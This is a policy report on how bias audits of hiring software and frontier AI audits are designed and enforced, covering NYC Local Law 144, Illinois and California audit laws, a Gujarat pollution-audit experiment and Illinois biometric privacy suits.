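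### Missing information about applicants

Applicants often do not state their race or sex, and auditors leave these people out of the ratios. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits. In several, the people left out far outnumbered those included.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing people could matter. Let n be the number of applicants known to belong to a group, s the number of them whom the tool selected, and x the number of applicants whose group is unknown. The group's true selection rate is lowest if all x people belong to it and the tool selected none of them. It is highest if all x belong to it and the tool selected every one. The true rate must therefore lie in this range:

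s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Dividing both ends by the selection rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

In the example from the start of this section, the tool selected 40 of 100 women and the top selection rate was 0.5, so the published ratio was 0.8. If there were also 50 applicants of unknown sex, the rate for women could be as low as 40/150, or about 0.27, if all 50 were women and none were selected. It could be as high as 90/150, or 0.6, if all 50 were women and all were selected. With the top rate kept at 0.5, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2.

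The upper limit exceeds 1 because the calculation holds the men's rate fixed at 0.5. If the women's rate were 0.6, women would be the most selected group, so their ratio would be 1 and the men's would be 0.83.

The range is very wide for very small groups. If the tool selected one of two known Pacific Islander applicants and 50 people's race is unknown, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.04 to 1.96.

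The researchers applied this method to the audits that gave the number of unknown applicants. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70% had a lower bound below 0.8. The lower bound is a worst case because it assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely.

The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that people who did not state their group are divided among the groups in the same proportions as people who did. If women are half of the known applicants, 25 of the 50 unknown applicants would be women. Women's selection rate would then lie between 40/125 and 65/125, and their impact ratio between 0.64 and 1.04. Under this assumption, 28% of the lower bounds were below 0.8. The researchers preferred the wider bounds for their main result, partly because earlier studies suggested that people who withhold this information differ from people who give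 it.

Both percentages give the share of ratios whose true value could be below 0.8, given the published data. They do not estimate how many tools have a true ratio that low. Both are pessimistic in one respect, because even the milder version allows that the tool may have rejected every unknown applicant. Both also include ratios that were below 0.8 as published.

Auditors could narrow the range by using the selection rate among the unknown applicants, which employers should already have. Suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 people of unknown sex. In the worst case for women, the 30 rejected people were women and the 20 selected people were not, which gives a rate of 40/130. The best case is the reverse, with a rate of 60/120. The impact ratio then lies between 0.62 and 1.0, instead of between 0.53 and 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require the selection rate for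 unknown applicants.

Local Law 144 does at least require audits to report the number of applicants whose demographic category is unknown, and nobody could have calculated any bounds without that number. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard, explains that such details belong in the published report because regulators and buyers work from it, not from the code behind it, and can check only what it contains.

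Some auditors and vendors were much more confident than their data justified. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Another report, based entirely on test data, marked every result green.

### Which results reach the public

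Wright and colleagues had examined a smaller and earlier set of reports, from the fieldwork in autumn 2023. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, nine were below 0.8, or about 2%. (The paper also gives a figure of 96% above 0.8, which does not match its own count.)

This figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the later finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio, because it counts low ratios rather than audits. The nine low ratios could all come from one report or be spread over nine of the 13. The samples also differ, since Gerchick and colleagues covered another year and included reports that vendors had posted themselves.

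Low ratios may be rare in the 2023 reports because few tools produce them, because auditors measured badly, or because employers published mainly favourable results. Wright and colleagues think the first explanation is unlikely. The auditors in the companion study said that in their experience many hiring tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Some of these auditors had clients who had withheld audits.

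The researchers knew of one case that may fit, in which an employer had published an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic categories and removed it before the fieldwork began. The employer did not reply when they asked about it. It may have been hiding a bad result, or it may have stopped using the tool in New York, in which case it no longer had to publish anything.

Selective publication can distort the public record even if many employers publish bad results. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If a quarter of those 40 publish, along with three-quarters of the other 60, the public sees 55 audits. Of these, 10 have a low ratio, which is 18% of the published audits, compared with 40% of all the audits.

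The evidence for selective publication is suggestive but indirect. The auditors spoke from experience and gave no count, and people who sell audits have some interest in describing the market as full of biased tools. In the later sample, many organisations did publish ratios below 0.8. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare published audits with unpublished ones, which would be possible if employers had to send every audit to the city.

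An employer can also influence the result by choosing data from a favourable period, or conclude after seeing a poor result that the law never covered its tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers and auditors often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. For the 25 reports they found from 2023, they could locate only 13 follow-ups from 2024, though a missing report does not prove a violation.

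The legal risk in publishing a low ratio comes mainly from disparate impact claims, which allege that a practice harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended it. In 2026 the federal government moved to stop treating such gaps as sufficient grounds for liability. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on June 9 that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact law, including the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, was unconstitutional. The EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of those guidelines and by October had sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

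An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 therefore has less to fear from the EEOC than it did in 2023. The opinion does not eliminate lawsuits from rejected applicants or claims under state law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Local Law 144 still does not protect employers from such claims when they publish.

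## Who audits, who pays and what auditors may see

Under Local Law 144, employers publish bias audits by firms they usually choose and pay. The vendor that built the hiring tool often holds the data, and the law does not require the vendor to share it. An auditor therefore has to satisfy the employer and get the vendor's cooperation, even though the audit may embarrass both.

The market is small. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditors behind the 44 reports they collected, and three firms wrote more than half of them: Holistic AI (20%), DCI Consulting Group (20%) and BABL AI (16%). Clients tended to keep the same auditor. Of the 13 reports from 2023 that had a successor in 2024, almost all had one by the same auditor. An employer may sensibly keep an auditor who already knows its systems, but a firm that hopes to sell the same audit every year risks losing future fees if it reports something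 unwelcome.

### What independence means

The city's rule disqualifies auditors who were involved in developing the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either, according to JD Supra's *NYC Local Law 144*. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, or no paid auditor would qualify. The rule doesn't require expertise, so in theory anyone who isn't disqualified can sell a bias audit. It also doesn't stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.

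*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) reserves "third-party auditor" for someone the audited organisation did not hire, such as a regulator or a journalist, and calls a hired outsider an "external auditor". Local Law 144 requires only an external auditor.

*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), the companion to Wright and colleagues' search for published audits, gives the best account of how these auditors work. The team sent 42 invitations and interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. Some auditors with published reports did not take part. In *Code & conduct*, a policy report based on the same interviews, Groves (2024) thanks Holistic AI and staff of BABL AI by name. The report does not name DCI, but some participants chose to remain anonymous.

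The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared companies for an audit, some carried out the audit, some also advised on how to fix problems, and some certified that an audit had followed the proper procedure. Two who prepared companies refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an independent auditor should not give advice. Others saw no conflict, and one said that working closely with clients on their data made for a better audit.

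The two who refused the title also said that wider consultancy paid better than audits, which a client may buy only once a year. An auditor who hopes to sell consultancy has another reason to keep the client happy. American financial auditors face stricter rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars them from selling certain other services to companies they audit, and a dedicated board oversees them. Groves and colleagues suggest a similar body for algorithm auditors.

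Interviewees reported that some employers did their own early audits, arguing that a separate department counted as independent. The bar on auditors who work for the employer would seem to make those audits invalid. But nobody has to approve an auditor in advance, so an employer could publish such an audit and wait for someone to object.

Gerchick and colleagues also warn of "opinion shopping", in which a company tries several auditors and uses the most favourable result. They give no evidence that employers have done this, but auditors have enough freedom over data and methods to reach different results. Suppose, for illustration, that each auditor independently had a 50% chance of finding no ratio below 0.8. A company that tried three auditors would then have a seven in eight chance of getting at least one clean report.

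### Getting the data

Interviewees had more trouble getting the data for a bias audit than doing the arithmetic, which is simple. One described the vendor as the only adversary in the process and said the auditor had to be "kind of aggressive" to get the necessary information. Two others said non-disclosure agreements between clients and vendors had blocked access. Auditors often worked through a database or programming interface that gave them only limited data.

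Many employers also had no record of applicants' race or sex. The city prohibits auditors from inferring this information, but interviewees said auditors often inferred it from names. One client without data on sex assumed an even split, because the US population is about half women. If an auditor assumes that women make up half the applicants and half of those selected, the impact ratio is 1 regardless of whom the tool selected.

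Even with complete records, an auditor must decide which ones to use. One interviewee said the city's guidance hardly mentions sampling, so an auditor acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Clients can also skew the data unintentionally. One auditor said some clients shared little at first and gave full access only after early results showed a problem. The extra data might correct a real error, but clients whose first results looked good had no reason to share more, so errors in their favour were less likely to be found.

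Auditors also had to persuade clients that the law applied to them. Prospective clients argued that their software did not "substantially assist" a decision, or asked whether an audit was worth the money. Both sides have a financial interest in how broadly the law is read, because a broader reading requires more employers to pay for audits. According to Groves, some clients preferred to wait to see whether the city would penalise anyone.

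Others paid for an audit and then withheld it. An interviewee who had worked at a vendor said that "everybody is scared" of publishing a ratio below 0.8. The auditor has no duty to publish the report or send it to the city.

Vendors sometimes publish audits that the law does not require. Groves and colleagues found 19 audits in the law's first six months, and five came from vendors, presumably because a published audit helps sell the product. A vendor also controls the data, so its auditor avoids the main obstacle that an employer's auditor faces.

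### What each kind of access can show

Cen and Alur compare what an auditor can learn from different parts of an AI system.

| What the auditor can examine | What it can reveal | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Missing or under-represented groups; poor data handling | How the finished model behaves |
| Training procedure | What the developer optimised for and which checks it ran | How the finished model behaves |
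| Model structure, without the learned values | Inputs, outputs and how the components fit together | How the finished model behaves |
| Finished model, by queries only ("black-box" access) | Its responses to any input the auditor chooses | The developer's reasons and practices |
| Finished model, including the learned values | Its responses and its internal workings | The developer's reasons and practices |

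The first three rows share a weakness, which is that the same data, procedure or structure can produce models that behave very differently. Auditing them can still expose bad decisions. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking system gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have led Facebook to question the weighting.

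They conclude that every auditor should get at least black-box access. This lets auditors gather evidence about the actual system without seeing its code, and they can use the same test on many products. Local Law 144 does not guarantee even this access, so an auditor may receive only historical records of the people who happened to apply.

If those records show an impact ratio of 0.7 for women, the auditor can report the gap but may not be able to tell whether the tool reacts to signs of an applicant's sex or to differences in experience. With black-box access, the auditor could submit pairs of résumés that are identical except for the first name and compare the scores. Gerchick and colleagues say the published reports rarely state what access the auditor had. They want lawmakers to consider going beyond black-box access in future laws, for example by letting auditors run tests on a model's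 internals remotely without seeing the learned values.

Black-box test results match how a system behaves in practice only if the developer supplies the version that customers use and that version behaves the same way during a test. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Cen and Alur understate this limit of black-box testing when they write that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice.

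An auditor also needs to know what the evidence must prove. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical test that starts from a presumption, much as a criminal trial presumes innocence. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. If the auditor presumes that the tool treats the sexes equally, the presumption stands, because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six. If the auditor instead presumes that the true ratio is below 0.8 until the company shows otherwise, the company fails, because its measured ratio is exactly 0.8. The city's rules mention statistical significance in connection with how much data an audit needs, but they don't specify which presumption to use.

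### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Nobody has repeated a sample of New York's bias audits to see whether auditors skew their results to please clients. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat did this with pollution audits. The state required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and the factories hired and paid their own auditors.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this arrangement. They describe the two-year experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 plants at random into a control group, which kept the old system, and a treatment group with new rules:

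- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee.
- Technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure known as back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. In the treatment group, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Some audit firms worked in both groups and reported more truthfully at the treatment plants, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character.

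The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. That is a modest cut, enough to move a plant from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd if pollution followed a bell curve.

The plants in the treatment group got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. AI audit laws have adopted almost none of these changes.

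| Feature | Gujarat treatment group | Local Law 144 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | Employer or vendor | Developer |
| Who pays | Central fund | Employer or vendor | Developer |
| How the fee is set | Fixed in advance | By negotiation | By negotiation, but it may not depend on the result |
| Independent repeat checks | Random sample | None required | None required |
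| Bonus for accuracy | In the second year | None | None |

New York City could copy the back-checks fairly easily by giving a second auditor the same records and comparing the ratios. Truthful audits might still change less in New York, where the law sets no passing score, than in Gujarat, where the regulator could punish a plant that exceeded the legal limit.

### Illinois: yearly audits from 2028

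Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Advocates had also pushed for them in California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies as one, whichever is later.

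SB 315 fills one gap in the New York City rule by requiring auditors to have expertise. They must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Financial auditors have long had such standards, but MultiState estimates that the AI safety field has about a year and a half from the law's passage to build the expertise and infrastructure for its own audits.

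Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, an official version of the bill that predates the signed act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, and the audit provisions don't limit how long the same auditor may serve. By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act bars an auditor from auditing the same large online platform for more than ten consecutive years, as Cen and Alur note.

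The auditor must judge whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, and must assess the developer's internal controls. The law mainly requires the developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. Because the developer writes the framework, an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak one. For example, if a framework promises to test whether each new model can help users develop biological weapons, the auditor can check that the tests took place and that managers acted on the results. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether the tests were hard enough or whether the model is safe.

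The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to Wilson Sonsini. The engrossed text lets the developer require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them to take notes or make copies. The text does not expressly give auditors the right to query a model, though they could argue that tests are reasonably necessary. If they were limited to documents, they could not confirm that the model behaves as the documents describe. A ban on notes and copies would also make it difficult for a second auditor to check the first one's work, since the first one's files might contain little.

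Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to Illinois's attorney general and emergency management agency. The report must describe material deviations from the law, the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest. Illinois officials will have a register of large developers, so they will know which reports are missing, whereas an employer in New York City can hide an unwelcome audit.

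The developer makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. Officials can ask to see the report, but under the engrossed text they see it with the same redactions. Another provision exempts any unredacted copy that officials hold from public records requests, so the drafters expected the state to obtain some.

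Under the audit provisions, a favourable report gives the developer no immunity, and an unfavourable one could help the attorney general build a case. The main legal benefit of commissioning an audit is avoiding the penalty for not having one. Developers may satisfy the Illinois law by complying with a federal regime that the state designates as equivalent, but only if that regime also requires independent audits.

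### California: approved assessors

California has started by building a supply of AI auditors. Governor Newsom approved SB 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law creates a state framework for qualifying and designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies that assess the risks and safeguards of AI systems, according to ISE Magazine's pre-signing article *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

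ISE Magazine describes SB 813 as support for an "ecosystem" of evaluators, which suggests that developers may decide for themselves whether to use one. If so, their decision would depend on what they gain from an assessment. An early draft offered a large benefit to developers who obtained a certificate from an approved body. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the certificate would have given them an affirmative defence against certain civil claims, which they could have used to defeat a lawsuit. That draft used a different name for the approved bodies and had the attorney general designate them, and the defence may not have become law.

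Such a defence would encourage developers to seek assessments, but it would also increase the pressure on assessors to be lenient. If a certificate saved a developer $10 million in expected damages, the developer could pay a lenient assessor generously. State approval can exclude unqualified firms, but it doesn't remove that pressure if developers still choose and pay the assessor. Under Gujarat's old system, pollution auditors misreported even though the regulator had approved them.

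## How a city agency looks for violations

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144 mainly by waiting for complaints. It received two between July 2023 and June 2025, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells compliance documents. The department received 525 complaints under the city's paid time off law in 2025 and opened 305 investigations, according to Hearing Hearings' *FY 2027 Preliminary Budget Hearing*, a summary of a City Council session.

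The low number could mean that employers obey Local Law 144, or that people with complaints never reach the department. The office of New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, which audits state and local agencies, investigated. Its staff interviewed officials, read the department's procedures, tested the city's complaint line and repeated one of the department's compliance reviews. Their December 2025 report called the enforcement system "ineffective".

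### How a complaint gets lost

A rejected applicant first has to suspect that an employer broke the law. In Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, the journalist Hilke Schellmann said "job-seekers are none the wiser" because they get a rejection, or no reply, without learning why. The law requires employers to tell candidates about the software, but an employer that skips both the notice and the audit deprives applicants of their main clue.

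An applicant who suspects a violation has to find out where to report it. The department's website had no explicit instructions for complaints about hiring software, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, one of the three firms behind most of the published bias audits. DCI has mixed interests here, because stricter enforcement would bring it customers, but the Comptroller also criticised the quality of published audits, some of which may be DCI's.

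Many New Yorkers would call 311, the city's phone line for information and complaints, to report a violation. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about AEDTs. Three reached DCWP, and eight went to the state's Department of Labor, which does not enforce the city's law. On the remaining call, an operator told the caller to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

Three of the 12 calls reached the right department. Because the sample is so small, the true share of calls that get there could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 57%. Even at the top of that range, more than four in ten calls would not reach the right department.

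The agency also has to keep usable records of complaints. City staff did not log most of the test calls as AEDT complaints, and the department's records lacked information on what people had complained about and how their cases ended.

The department received only two complaints in two years, and misrouting alone can't explain so few. If a quarter of complaints reach the department, people tried to complain only about eight times in a city of 8.5 million. Most potential complaints are probably never filed because applicants don't know that software scored them or that the law exists.

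When a complaint does arrive, the agency needs an investigator who can judge it. In June 2025, then-Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the City Council that her department had no expertise in AI or discrimination (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). She added that the administration in office when the law passed had given the department no new resources to make up for this.

The department could ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation to help decide whether a tool was an AEDT, but it did not do so consistently (Cunningham and Witt, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026). The department also had a formal "Enforcement Workbook", but according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), its staff did not use it when deciding whether a company might be breaking the law.

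Mayuga described the department's approach as "education-first" and listed roundtables, a set of common questions, and messages to community and business groups. The Comptroller found minimal outreach. Both accounts could be true if the department did most of this work around the time the law took effect and then stopped.

### The review of 32 companies

The department did review 32 companies without waiting for complaints. All had published bias audits, and the department took their names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. It found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

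The 17 potential violations are unproven, and some companies may account for more than one. The size of the gap still suggests that the department's reviewers missed things that were visible in public documents. According to DLA Piper, the Comptroller presumed that the same failure to follow procedure had affected other cases.

Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither could have found an employer that uses an AEDT and publishes nothing, which is a more basic violation. To look for such employers, the Comptroller's staff searched federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for companies that sold or used hiring software. The department had not pursued such leads.

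The agency also did not routinely track when companies' audits expired. Doing so would take little work, because every published summary must give the date of the latest audit. A clerk with a list of those dates could write to each company whose audit was more than a year old. Even if the company had stopped using the tool, it would have to reply.

### Whether the department can investigate without a complaint

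*Null Compliance* says that Local Law 144 gives the department no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller concluded that the law allows the department to enforce it proactively, but that the department rarely does so.

The evidence better supports the Comptroller's reading. The department received two complaints in two years but reviewed 32 companies, so complaints can't have prompted most of those reviews. The department also defended its reliance on complaints by citing a lack of resources, not a lack of authority.

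An investigator needs no special power, however, to read a company's website. Cases are harder when the investigator needs internal records to see how much weight a score carried. The commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), although the law firm's account mainly concerns the city's consumer protection law. The department is allowed to look for violations but has mostly chosen not to, so Wright and colleagues were closer to describing its practice than its legal limits.

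### The department's reply

The department told the Comptroller that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of his 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to publish clear instructions for complaints, train its staff, track each complaint from start to finish and monitor the yearly audit requirement. It also promised to consult the technology office and use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools in its investigations.

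Timko and Schmidt list three things that it declined to do:

- research why so few people complain;
- create a process for finding violations beyond complaints;
- fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified.

The department fully accepted ten recommendations and partly accepted one, so it can have refused only two. The third item is probably the recommendation it partly accepted, since it said it might review some of the Comptroller's 17 findings.

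The refusals weaken the department's claim about compliance. It had little evidence of violations partly because it had looked at few companies and missed most of what the Comptroller's staff found at those companies. Studying why complaints were missing, or looking for violations without relying on complaints, could have shown whether the claim was correct.

Its argument about resources is stronger. According to Hearing Hearings, the department has about 40 enforcement lawyers for all the consumer and worker protection laws it administers. In 2025 the department recovered $44.4 million for more than 24,000 workers, mostly from one settlement with Starbucks over work schedules. A lawyer who moved from those cases to bias audits would win penalties for the city but no money for applicants.

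### What a violator could expect to pay

The review of 32 companies allows a rough calculation of the expected penalty, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. An employer that runs one unaudited tool for a year could owe at most about $547,500. (The exact figure is $546,500, because the law caps the penalty for a first violation at $500.) If the department catches one violation in 17, the expected penalty is

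$547,500 × 1/17 ≈ $32,000.

RiskTemplate says an independent audit costs $10,000 to $75,000 or more. Based on these figures, an employer that cared only about money would buy a $20,000 audit but skip a $50,000 one.

The fraction 1/17 is only a proxy for the probability of punishment, and it could be too high or too low. If only five of the Comptroller's 17 findings were real violations and the department caught one of them, the fraction would be 1/5 and the expected penalty would be $109,500. The department's one finding may also not have been among the 17.

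Other considerations lower the figure, probably by much more. The fraction describes only companies the department had already reviewed, and it never reviews most employers. Suppose the law covers 1,000 employers (an invented number) and the department reviews 32 of them at random. The chance that it both reviews an employer and notices the violation is then 32/1,000 × 1/17, or about 0.2%, and the expected penalty falls to about $1,000, which is less than any audit on the market costs.

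The Comptroller also found that the department rarely took enforcement action and had not checked whether companies fixed their violations.

### A stronger department in 2026

The department changed its approach in January 2026, when Samuel Levine became commissioner under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. Levine had run consumer protection at the FTC.

At first, his budget fell short of the mayor's ambitions. The preliminary version, discussed in March, gave the department $73.4 million, slightly less than the year before, and a hiring freeze was in place. By May the figure had risen to $78.5 million, according to *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026). Authorised posts rose from 484 to 561, and the plan is to add 181 in all by the 2029 fiscal year.

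An authorised post may be unfilled. The department had 409 active staff in May, fewer than the 425 it reported in March. The city's budget office had also estimated that recently passed laws would need 302 new posts. Levine said the first of the new posts would go to implementing major new laws, but he did not mention Local Law 144.

The department also set up a Research and Analytics Division, which uses data to find violations. In September 2026 the city announced the largest worker settlement in its history, $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash. More than $115 million will go to over 260,000 delivery workers, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Wins Record $131.5 Million From DoorDash for Delivery Workers* (2026). The division helped recover the money, as its head, Sam Krinsky, discussed in Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

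The DoorDash case covered a quarter of a million people, but it began with a few dozen workers' complaints about late or missing pay. Many of these workers had help from the Workers Justice Project, a labour group. The department then obtained detailed pay data and found thousands of other workers whom DoorDash had paid late or not at all.

There is no sign yet of a similar case under Local Law 144. Levine's May review of the department's 2026 cases included cases involving delivery apps, fast-food franchises, a storage company and employment agencies that had exploited job seekers, but none about a bias audit. The department may have sent warnings or opened investigations without announcing them.

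The agency could still turn its attention to the law. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described Levine's AI strategy as emphasising enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale said algorithmic decision-making was one of his early priorities and advised companies to make a list of their AEDTs.

### Why pay violations are easier to prove

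More staff and better data would not make a Local Law 144 case as simple as the one against DoorDash.

| | Delivery workers' minimum pay | Paid time off | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who notices a violation | A worker whose pay is short or late | A worker who cannot take leave | Often nobody outside the employer |
| Main evidence | Trip and pay records | Records of leave taken | The audit, the notices and the employer's account of how it uses a score |
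| How to test it | Compare pay with the legal minimum | Compare use of leave with a benchmark | Decide whether the score outweighed other criteria, then check the documents |
| What the affected person can recover | Unpaid wages and extra compensation | Money owed | Nothing from the city's penalty |

An agency can find paid-leave violations without a complaint. A study by the department and the Harvard Kennedy School found that half of employees with access to paid sick leave use it at least one day a year, according to the NYC Central Labor Council's *New DCWP reports show importance worker protection laws*. An employer whose records show much lower use is probably breaking the law.

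Suppose an employer has 20 workers, each with an independent 50% chance of taking at least one sick day. The chance that two or fewer take one is about 1 in 5,000. Real workers' decisions are not independent, and some workplaces have unusually healthy staff, so such a low probability does not prove a violation, but investigators can use it to decide which employers to visit first.

No such benchmark exists for hiring software, because nobody knows what share of employers should have published an audit. The city would first need a list of which employers use which tools. An investigator with subpoena power could ask vendors for their customer lists, but those would not show how each customer uses the scores.

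DoorDash workers can also help with future monitoring. The department is developing software that lets them send it their trip and earnings data, so it can spot underpayment early. Job applicants can't help in the same way because they usually have no score to send.

### How governments check their own systems

Local Law 144 applies to city agencies as well as private employers, according to *Null Compliance*. For most other government uses of AI, New York City relies on its agencies to report what they use. Under Local Law 35, the city publishes a yearly list of its algorithmic tools.

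DiNapoli has also audited this arrangement, and his first audit found that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", City & State (2023) reported. When his staff returned in August 2026, the city's technology office had partly carried out each of his three recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools, defined acceptable uses, or created procedures to check data quality and monitor the tools for accuracy and bias.

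The follow-up also criticised the office for relying on agencies to report their own tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A spokesperson for the office replied that the March 2026 list contained a record number of tools. That could reflect fuller reporting or greater use of AI. Without an independent count, the total does not show how many tools are missing from the list.

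State agencies had similar gaps. An audit covering January 2019 to November 2024 examined agencies that used AI for purposes such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls and catching fraudulent driver's licence applications, Government Technology reported. It found that none of them regularly audited their AI, according to *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* (Werner, 2025), an article published by the audit firm BABL AI. The motor vehicles department had exempted its facial recognition system from review.

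An agency that leaves a system off a list, or decides that a policy does not cover it, is much like an employer that decides its software is not an AEDT. Governments have one advantage in checking themselves because they pay for most of the software their agencies use. A city could compare its list of AI tools with its purchasing records and question any agency whose contracts don't match the list. This would miss free tools, as well as AI features that vendors add to products the city already owns.

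## Enforcement by private lawsuit: Illinois biometric privacy

Illinois gave no agency the job of enforcing its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). Instead, people enforce it by suing the companies that scan their fingerprints or faces. New York City's agency received two complaints about hiring software in two years. In Illinois, people filed more than 1,700 BIPA suits between 2019 and mid-2023, according to a count by business groups that a dissenting judge repeated in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023).

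### What companies must do

The legislature passed BIPA in 2008, when grocery stores and school cafeterias were trying out payment by fingerprint. A person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint, as the findings at the start of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) point out. The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face. A private company that handles such data must:

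- publish a written policy for destroying it once it has served its purpose, and no later than three years after the person's last contact with the company;
- tell people in writing, before collecting it, what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release;
- never sell it or otherwise profit from it, even with the person's consent;
- disclose it to others only with consent or under a few exceptions, such as a warrant;
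- protect it with reasonable care, by the standards of its industry.

An employer with a fingerprint time clock can meet most of these requirements with a policy and a release form. The act lets employers make signing the release a condition of employment, so a worker who objects may have to find another job. The act does not apply to many banks or to government agencies and their contractors, so people cannot use it to sue a police department over facial recognition.

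A single case is worth little to a lawyer, at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Lawyers therefore combine many claims in a class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position.

### Three rulings that raised the stakes

In 2014 Stacy Rosenbach bought her 14-year-old son a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park. He scanned his thumb to collect it during a school trip, and neither of them received a written notice or signed a release. She sued on his behalf. Six Flags argued that he had suffered no harm apart from the missing paperwork, and a state appeals court agreed that a "technical" violation was not enough to sue over.

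In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp.* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The judges held that people are injured when they lose the power to refuse, whether or not anyone later misuses the data. They also noted that the act could be enforced only through private suits. If people had to wait for identity theft before suing, the act could not prevent the harm the legislature had in mind.

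The next dispute was over how long people have to sue. A former employee of Black Horse Carriers, a trucking company, sued over its fingerprint time clock. The company argued for Illinois's one-year limit on lawsuits over publishing private information. An appeals court applied that limit to claims under some of BIPA's duties and a five-year limit to claims under others. In February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled in *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers, Inc.* that the five-year limit applies to all BIPA claims.

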